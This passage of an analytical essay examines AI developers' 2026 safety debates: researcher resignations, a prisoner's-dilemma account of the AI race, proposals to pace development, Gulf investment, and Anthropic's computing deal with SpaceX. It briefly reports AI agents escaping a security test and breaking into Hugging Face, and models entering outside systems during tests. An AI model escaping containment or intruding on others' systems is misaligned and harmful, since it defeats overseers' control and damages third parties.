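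These statements strongly support Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, and Marks also supports Coxon's explanation of why they carry on. The statements give less support to Coxon's verdict that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, since Hubinger agreed about the danger and still defended the company's effort.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But the figure is not outlandish. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

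### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Coxon's resignation followed a superficially similar one by Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and left in February 2026. The warning that drew most attention in Sharma's resignation letter, posted on X, was that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. Sharma also wrote that human wisdom had to grow as fast as the power to affect the world.

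Sharma's letter described having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" while working at Anthropic. The American Bazaar took this to insinuate a gap between what the company says about safety and what it does. Digital Watch's *AI safety leader quits Anthropic with global risk warning* reports that Sharma praised the job, planned to return to the UK to study poetry, and mentioned pressures that hindered long-term safety priorities. The race argument predicts such pressures, but Sharma does not attribute them to competitors in the quoted line, and people in many organisations could write the same sentence. The letter is therefore much weaker evidence about the race than Marks's explanation.

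### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic also changed its main safety commitment that February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, had included a pledge to halt development if the company failed to control those risks, but Anthropic removed that pledge. According to The Straits Times, the company's reason was that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and the result would be less safe overall.

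This is the clearest case of competition loosening a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. The decision may still have been right, since the danger would have remained if Anthropic had stopped while OpenAI, Google and xAI carried on. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the business, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it faced that choice.

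Developers have slowed down unilaterally for short periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had entered outside systems during tests. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some tests, and that Anthropic said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". By August 28, according to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. The pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its competitive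 position, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year.

### Why both companies may race

In a simple game, two companies can end up racing even though both would rather slow down. Each company chooses without knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives Company A's result first and Company B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Illustration | B slows down | B races |
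|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if nobody is reckless or greedy, so the objection can apply to a company full of people who are worried.

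Slowing down alone scores low because the company may lose customers and investors to its rival, and because safety may suffer if a less careful company takes the lead. Both are reasons for a company like Anthropic to carry on, so outsiders, and even employees, can seldom tell which one drove the decision.

Promising to slow down would not help, because each company would still gain by breaking its promise. A penalty would help if it took more than one point from any company that raced, whatever its rival did. A would then get less than 3 by racing against a slow rival and less than 1 by racing against a fast one, so slowing down would be the better choice either way. A law enforced by inspectors could impose such a penalty.

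The most questionable number is the 4. If AI might kill everyone, it would kill the winner too, so racing ahead of a slow rival may be worth less than it seems. If the 4 is changed to 2.5, neither company gains by breaking away once both have slowed down, though each should still race if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a company does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Trust and good information might then be enough to get both to slow down, without a penalty. A company whose leaders take a 10% risk of extinction seriously should see its situation as closer to this second game.

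The real race has more than two participants, including Chinese companies, and each can see what the others release and respond. Interacting repeatedly makes cooperation easier because a company can react when another breaks a promise, but having more participants makes cooperation harder.

### The case for slowing down together

Anthropic's leaders do not deny that there is a race. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, they call the company a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others. On this view, researchers make things worse if they persuade only the most careful company to stop. Dario Amodei also wrote, in passages quoted by The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while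 building it too fast is reckless. If it doesn't work for one company to stop alone, the remedy is for all developers to slow down at the same time.

The proposals grew more demanding during 2026. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, stated that requiring developers to publish their safety practices was no longer enough.

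On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Nolan later put the total above 1,300. Unlike most staff letters, this one was signed by executives and made its demand of a government. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down, such as tools for pacing development, but did not commit their employers to slowing down.

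The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter on September 4 whose signatories called on the developers to immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework that outside parties could verify, while governments worked on laws.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. He wanted to slow improvements in AI "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, quotes him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three steps:

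1. Companies give outside evaluators a place inside their operations, to check that work is proceeding responsibly.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments work with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, to make the effort global.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as employees and could report incidents. Altman promised something similar. Evaluators address the problem of trust in the game above, because a company can slow down more safely if someone independent can see what its rivals are doing. Evaluators can see this only if staff may talk to them freely, and whether staff could do so was in dispute when OpenAI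 dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Under the second step, Amodei wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If the lead were six months, they could slow down by six months at most. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him saying that a longer delay would create "significant national security risk". Competition between countries therefore limits how far companies can ease their competition with each other.

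In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei turned the general call into a proposal for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, give outside testers access and host evaluators in their offices, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The delay is meant to address recursive self-improvement by giving people time to test a model before it shapes its successor. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

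### The objectors' answer

Coxon also wanted coordination, and he thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American developers more viable. He disagreed with Anthropic over what a developer may do before such an agreement exists, and he asked researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

Coxon had two reasons. First, he wrote that someone who tries to solve alignment at speed should have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Anthropic's argument relies only on the weaker claim that its participation is better than its absence. Second, he objected to a private company making the decision, calling entry into the race's endgame a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the messaging service its staff use. This objection would still apply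 if Anthropic had judged the odds correctly, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.

Critics also dispute the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao to argue that Amodei's work at OpenAI on ever larger GPT models helped set off the boom that followed ChatGPT. A company cannot treat a race as inevitable if its own founders sped it up. However, this history doesn't show that other developers would slow down if Anthropic withdrew now.

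The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the companies exaggerate what stopping would cost. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". If he is right, a company would lose little revenue by slowing down alone, and the dilemma mostly disappears. But he offers no revenue figures, and companies sell agents partly because the agents can work unsupervised for long periods. His proposal also does less for someone who mainly fears AI that automates AI research, since Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent by themselves.

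Many objectors have given up on voluntary restraint. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, reports that they want governments to make the companies slow down, perhaps through something like an arms-control treaty between the United States and China. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which goes well beyond Amodei's delay of two or three months. The US government has chosen neither. When reporters asked about a slowdown in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he signed an agreement on voluntary steps that, in Izaguirre's account, largely lets the companies police themselves. The agreement lacks the penalty that would make slowing down the better choice in the first game.

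Objectors can also cite the companies' own statements. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. Anthropic could not yet meet this standard for superintelligence, because Hubinger has admitted that the company has no plan for it. Applied strictly, the standard would require a developer that could not meet it to stop, whatever its rivals did, which is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped.

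### Charges of self-interest

Critics outside the safety movement suspect the call to slow down is itself a competitive move. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from competition.

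Sacks's challenge has some merit. A company can reasonably refuse to stop alone, but by the evening of September 12 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had all endorsed Amodei's direction. The four men could have begun negotiating a limit, and it is harder for them to claim that nobody else will slow down after they have all publicly agreed to do so. They could still point to China and to the difficulty of checking each other's work.

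We can judge the motive behind a proposal better by who it would burden than by who proposed it. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors and cost Anthropic little. A mandatory delay before using a much stronger model would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Testing rules are somewhere in between, since large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones.

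The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the methods for measuring danger on which the rest of the framework depended. Companies would benefit from preemption immediately, while the measurements would still have to be invented. Anthropic's June framework accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as what Anthropic proposes, and it leaves states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

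Critics also accuse Anthropic of asking for regulation in public while weakening it in private. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company's leaders lobbied "to kill and water down regulation" and broke the promise on which they founded it. Anthropic says it has supported several state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. Both accounts could be true of different bills, or of the same bill before and after amendment, so resolving the dispute requires knowing what the company asked legislators to change.

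Some people also read Hubinger's post as fear marketing because it appeared weeks before an IPO that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Talk of great danger implies great power, which may appeal to investors. But saying that the company has no plan for its most important problem is an odd way to attract them. People with nothing to sell have given similar odds, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

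A developer would show its concern for safety more convincingly by making a commercial sacrifice than by issuing a statement. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but Nolan had reported a few days earlier that its timetable was already slipping towards 2027. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

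## The view that staying at the frontier justifies money from contested leaders

Anthropic defends developing frontier AI by arguing that having a careful company at the frontier is better than having none. Staying there costs more every year, so the same argument can also justify where the money comes from. Dario Amodei used it that way in a July 2025 Slack message to staff that WIRED obtained. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, two Gulf monarchies, and that this would probably enrich "dictators".

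### Amodei's argument for taking Gulf money

Amodei's reasoning comes to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic does more good at the frontier than behind it. Amodei took this for granted.
2. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest. Without access to it, staying at the frontier is "substantially harder".
3. Authoritarian governments become dangerous when they control the supply chain of AI, such as chips and large data centres. They could use it to gain military dominance or to put pressure on democracies.
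4. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" gives them no such control.
5. The rulers would still profit, which is "a real downside". But "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on.
6. Only a rule that bound every company could stop the industry's drift towards the Gulf. Anthropic had pushed for a rule against big data centres there and lost, and its competitors now accept much more than money.

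He concluded that Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to anything else, and should "hold firm" if investors asked for more. He guessed that the amount was "likely still many billions".

This is a better argument than a plain appeal to necessity, because Amodei admits the harm and says in advance where he would stop. It can also be defended against the objection that Anthropic should have set an example. MGX, the Abu Dhabi state investment company, already backed OpenAI and xAI when it first bought into Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM. Refusing its investment would have cost Anthropic money without keeping Abu Dhabi out of AI.

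The sums were also large for Anthropic at the time. Fortune (2026) puts its value in March 2025 at $61.5 billion, less than the pool of money Amodei described. Amazon, one of its main backers, had invested about $8 billion in instalments since 2023.

Amodei himself pointed out the weakest premise, the fourth, which deals with formal control and hardware. An investor who might join the next funding round has "soft power" over the company even without a vote, because the company can give way in the hope of more money. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without giving something in return. His only safeguard against this was the promise to hold firm.

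### The Saudi refusal and the charge of hypocrisy

Sixteen months earlier, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. The stake had cost $500 million and was by then worth over $1 billion. Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. In a CNBC report, reproduced as Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a source said that executives had cited national security.

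Amodei had also written that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes that line alongside the memo. Tangermann was much harsher in *Leaked Slack Messages*, written for the news site Futurism. He noted that Anthropic bases its chatbot's guiding principles partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, accused the UAE's royal family of detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers, and concluded that Anthropic had abandoned its ethics for cash.

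Amodei expected the charge of hypocrisy. He complained that the press and social media were "always looking for hypocrisy", and argued that a company can support a ban on something and then, if the ban fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly do it too without being inconsistent. This argument is sound up to a point. A factory owner who campaigns for a pollution tax isn't a hypocrite for running the factory before the tax exists.

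However, the defence doesn't quite fit the case. The rule Anthropic had campaigned for was about data centres, and Amodei still refused to build any in the Gulf, so he needed no defence on that point. Anthropic had refused Saudi investment without waiting for a rule that bound its competitors. If a minority Saudi stake was a security risk in 2024, it is hard to see why a purely financial Emirati stake was safe in 2025. Anthropic might think the governments differ, but WIRED reported that the company had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed.

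A less flattering explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic had very little to lose by turning away a buyer. FTX was selling existing shares to repay its customers, so Anthropic would have received none of the money. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much the company would give up for the principle.

### Enrichment, leverage and respectability

People who object to money from a contested leader may worry about any of three harms. The deal may enrich the leader, who can then spend the proceeds on hospitals or prisons. It may give the leader leverage to make the company do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Or it may make the leader more respectable, because other people are more willing to do business with someone linked to an admired company.

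Each harm needs a different remedy. Non-voting shares deal only with leverage. A cap on returns would limit enrichment, though few investors would accept one. Keeping an investor's name secret would deny it respectability, but would also stop staff and the public from finding out who owns part of the company.

In his memo, Amodei discusses at length the leverage that investors could gain over Anthropic, and he concedes that the investment could enrich the rulers. The passages WIRED published barely address whether it would also make them more respectable. Under the heading "Comms Headaches", Amodei discusses the problems publicity could cause Anthropic, but not its value to the rulers.

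### The investments that followed

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested first. Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in a round that closed in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (Bloomberg, 2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that the company had previously ignored. MGX joined in February 2026, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026). Both funds invested again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

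| Round | Total raised | Earlier target | Gulf state investors | What they put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | – | QIA | Undisclosed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion, then $20 billion | MGX (a co-lead) and QIA | MGX: hundreds of millions, by one report; QIA: undisclosed |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $30 billion from financial institutions | MGX and QIA | Undisclosed |

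The only figure in the last column comes from Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), which described talks still in progress. If MGX did invest hundreds of millions of dollars, it supplied at most about 3% of the February round. That amount is far less than the $100 billion in Amodei's memo, although QIA may have invested more.

The rulers have made money. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between the September 2025 round and its stock-market listing in November 2026, though each early share gained less because the company issued many new ones. If Qatar had invested $500 million and its shares had risen sixfold, it would have gained $2.5 billion. That is less than 0.5% of the assets of its fund, which manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya.

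A stake of that size would barely change what Qatar's rulers can afford. But it probably didn't matter much to Anthropic's finances either, so an objector can fairly ask why the company bothered. The respectability Qatar's rulers gain from investing depends less on the size of the stake, since an investor can publicize a small stake as widely as a large one.

The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that MGX "touted" its part in the May round, and quoted the fund's social media post saying it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". A state fund was using Anthropic's reputation for caution to describe its own purposes. The effect is probably modest, because MGX already had several famous partners by then. Still, this is the clearest of the three harms in these rounds, and the one Amodei discussed least.

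The evidence for leverage is weaker. No Gulf fund can outvote the founders and the trust that control Anthropic. Informal influence is harder to observe from outside. MGX has stakes in three rival developers, so it could reward whichever one pleased it most, but depriving another of funds would hurt its own investment. Its owner's aims may go beyond profit. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 after ChatGPT set off a global scramble for dominance in AI.

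### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Amodei said it would be substantially harder, not impossible, to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. A fair test is therefore whether the company would have lost much by refusing the money.

Anthropic probably didn't need Gulf money in either of its two funding rounds in 2026. In the earlier round, it first discussed raising about $10 billion, then doubled the target after investors showed far more interest than it had expected, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round*. It then raised $30 billion. Without Gulf investors, the round would have fallen below its first target only if they had supplied more than $20 billion of that.

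Anthropic also raised far more than its target in May. EnterpriseAM, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company sought $30 billion from financial institutions, less than half of the $65 billion it raised. Some of that total may have come from corporate partners not included in the original target, so the excess could be smaller than $35 billion, but it would still be many times any Gulf contribution on record.

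The September 2025 round is less clear. Three American investment firms led it, and QIA was one of about twenty significant investors that Anthropic named, which suggests the round would have closed without QIA. But there is no public information on how much QIA paid or whether anyone else wanted its shares.

Amodei's defenders have three replies. He wrote in July 2025, when he could not know how eager other investors would become. Even when a funding round is full, competition from an extra bidder raises the share price and leaves existing owners with more of the company. And by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will need more computing than it has already ordered, so a relationship with a large state fund could be useful later.

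The reply about hindsight is a good defence of the memo, but not of what Anthropic did next. By February 2026 the company knew it had more willing investors than it had planned for. If it had been accepting Gulf money out of necessity, it should have stopped then, but instead MGX became a co-lead. The remaining reasons, that the money was useful and the terms were good, are a much weaker justification for enriching people whom Amodei called dictators.

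The argument also has an internal problem. If Anthropic can't stay at the frontier without a ruler's money, that ruler has leverage, whatever voting rights the shares carry. If Anthropic can easily do without the money, the ruler loses that leverage, but staying at the frontier no longer justifies taking it. Amodei's position is easiest to defend if the money helps a good deal but Anthropic could bear to lose it. The stock market listing made the money easier to do without, because a company that can sell shares to the public depends less on any one fund. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's.

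The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that Anthropic does more good at the frontier, which can't be tested with funding records. Mowshowitz gives some reason to doubt it, since he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety when it addressed investors. If being at the frontier doesn't lead Anthropic to act differently from its competitors, the case for making moral compromises to stay there fails, however scarce capital is.

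### OpenAI's deals in the Gulf

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in the direction that worried Amodei. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with backing from MGX, and four months later it said it planned to build a data centre in Abu Dhabi. MGX also took part in OpenAI's funding round of November 2026. Neither company has fully disclosed how much of its capital comes from Gulf states, so we can't say which has done more to enrich their rulers.

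Hosting a data centre gives a government more leverage over a developer than owning shares does. A fund that owns shares can sell them or decline to buy more, but a government that hosts a data centre controls the land, the police and usually the electricity, and could threaten to interrupt work that the developer cannot quickly move. Amodei wrote that other companies typically thought it was fine to hand their largest training runs to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. WIRED thought he was referring to a US agreement with the UAE for a site drawing five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce.

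OpenAI describes the Abu Dhabi plan as part of an effort to help foreign governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the US". On this view, American involvement is the safeguard because the US government can attach conditions to the chips. A defender could add that Gulf states will build data centres whether or not American companies take part, and that it's better for them to depend on American suppliers than on Chinese ones. This applies Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier to customers and hosts. Anyone who accepts the argument from one company but not the other has to explain why, and the best available explanation is that hosting gives a government physical leverage that owning shares does not.

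OpenAI's leaders have also lent contested leaders more respectability by meeting them in person. When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined him at a meeting with the Saudi crown prince. WIRED noted that Anthropic's leaders were absent.

### Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX gained when it acquired xAI. Anthropic said it was taking all of the site's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In this deal the developer pays the contested leader, and the amounts are far larger than any Gulf stake on record.

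The deal grew quickly, and the later agreements cover more capacity and bind both companies for longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the terms first disclosed, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) compared SpaceX's final prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October.

| Terms | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
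|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Notice to cancel, for either side | 90 days, after the first three months | 90 days, from January or March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | November 2026 | April or May 2027 |

The claim of necessity is much stronger for SpaceX's chips than it was for Gulf money. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic had struggled with capacity and capped usage at peak hours. Many investors could have provided money, but very few companies could have spared hundreds of thousands of working chips within weeks. Colossus 1 was available partly because SpaceX had trouble using it for Musk's chatbot, Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes the trouble to mismatched chips and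 delays in connecting the site to SpaceX's other data centres.

The enrichment is also far greater. Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, and the maximum total exceeds the $100 billion that Amodei had thought the whole Middle East might invest. Cape Fear Advisors found that one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, already supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

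An Anthropic employee could object to the SpaceX deal on the company's own terms. Anthropic justifies its work by claiming that less careful developers would otherwise lead, yet it is now paying a competitor enormous sums. Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic before the deal, and Grok's antisemitic posts had caused a scandal in July 2025. But SpaceX can't train Grok on chips it has rented to someone else. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined some of the company's own projects and has warned that renting out chips may be more profitable than developing new AI. The contract may therefore slow Grok's development while making money for its owner.

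SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, because computing power was scarce. If that was true, Musk would have lost little had Anthropic refused. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract, but Google's decision to rent capacity too makes the claim plausible.

Musk has leverage over Anthropic because he can take the chips back. He wrote in May that the short rental term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told the regulator that either side could leave without contractual penalty. From early 2027, Musk could give three months' notice and withdraw computing power that Anthropic's customers rely on. After news that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen, according to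 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

But the dependence is mutual. A supplier that earns a third of its revenue from one customer would lose a lot of money by cutting it off, and Anthropic has the same right to leave. Also, Amodei's main fear about the Gulf was that governments would turn AI into military power, whereas SpaceX is an American company under American law. Even so, a rival who can reclaim the hardware has more power over Anthropic than a fund with a small minority stake.

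Anthropic's name was also useful to Musk. As Willison (2026) noted at the time, SpaceX disclosed the contract in a version of its prospectus published three weeks before the final one. It cited the contract as an example of how it could sell computing power to outsiders. Investors would probably have bought SpaceX shares anyway, but a three-year contract with a leading developer must have made its AI business look sounder.

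The deal may also harm people who have nothing to do with either company. SpaceX runs gas turbines to power its data centres in the Memphis area, and neighbours breathe the exhaust. By July 2026 a lawsuit sought to shut down the turbines at Colossus 2, which Anthropic also uses, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the required permits. *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, a Chinese business brief from 钛媒体, said a lower court would probably order a shutdown until SpaceX had the permits, but might allow it some time to comply.

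Someone could object to the turbines without objecting to Musk. Unlike the enrichment, this harm has a straightforward remedy, since Anthropic could make permits a condition of payment. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because SpaceX argued in June that it did not have to file the agreements publicly.

### The lack of recorded staff objections

The articles on the memo in WIRED, The Decoder and Futurism quote no employee who objected to it. The coverage of the later funding rounds, OpenAI's Gulf projects and the SpaceX contract doesn't mention a staff protest either, and nothing comparable to the Google letters on military work has become public.

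This is weak evidence that staff agreed. Amodei announced the decision on an internal channel, where any replies would have stayed private unless leaked. Someone passed the memo to WIRED, perhaps in protest, but the article doesn't give the person's motive. Amodei's care in answering objections also suggests he expected some from his own staff.

Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. Each funding round raised the value of their shares, and the SpaceX deal eased a chip shortage that was holding back their work. An investor is also harder to organise against than a weapons contract. The people who signed the Project Maven letter could ask Google to stop one specific activity, but an engineer who dislikes MGX would be asking Anthropic to return money it had already mixed with other investors' money.

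## The view that executives' political donations implicate their staff

Staff said little in public about Gulf investors or Musk's computing deal, but they openly protested political donations that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made with his own money. The view that such donations implicate staff rests on two claims. The first is that a donation from someone who runs a company is partly the company's act, because it serves the company's interests, has more influence because of the donor's position, and comes from a fortune that employees helped create. The second is that employees share some responsibility for what their company does. Most of the dispute at OpenAI was about the first claim.

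### The Brockmans' gifts

In September 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) examined the group's filing on January 2. The Brockmans' gift was the largest from any donor in the second half of 2025 and about a quarter of what the group raised in that period.

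The couple also promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and allied groups that began work in August 2025. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the network as a $100 million push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. The network disputes this, saying it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

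The Brockmans paid half of the $50 million they had promised Leading the Future. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group expected the other $25 million in the first quarter of 2026 and that it had not arrived by the end of June. The Information's profile of the couple counted the full $50 million as given, though that was the amount promised. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese report published after Trump's AI safety agreement of September 2026, also describes a $25 million donation from the couple to the group, but this may be the first gift. No second payment was known at the start of October.

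Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress and narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on Bores's race, where supporters of AI safeguards outspent his opponents by more than two to one.

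### Brockman's defence

Brockman explained the gifts in an interview that WIRED published in February 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* quotes him calling AI "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and saying that what mattered most was "getting that right and making that benefit everyone". He said he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI. On this account, he was supporting a government that favours the technology and did not mean to endorse everything else it does.

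WIRED also asked him about two people federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis that January. He replied that AI brings people together and could matter far more than their current divisions, but he did not comment directly on the deaths.

Brockman's motive may well have been as narrow as he said. But MAGA Inc. helps to elect Trump's allies, who will vote on immigration as well as technology, so a donor who cares about only one of those subjects still pays for both. His defence is therefore stronger against the charge that he shares Trump's politics than against the charge that he helped to advance them.

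### The dispute inside OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain its relationship with Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting as tense. Employees had also complained about OpenAI's own lobbying, particularly its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

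OpenAI responded on June 1 with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The company wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It added that employees were equally free to donate and would also speak only for themselves.

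Some of the critics welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show it to congressional aides.

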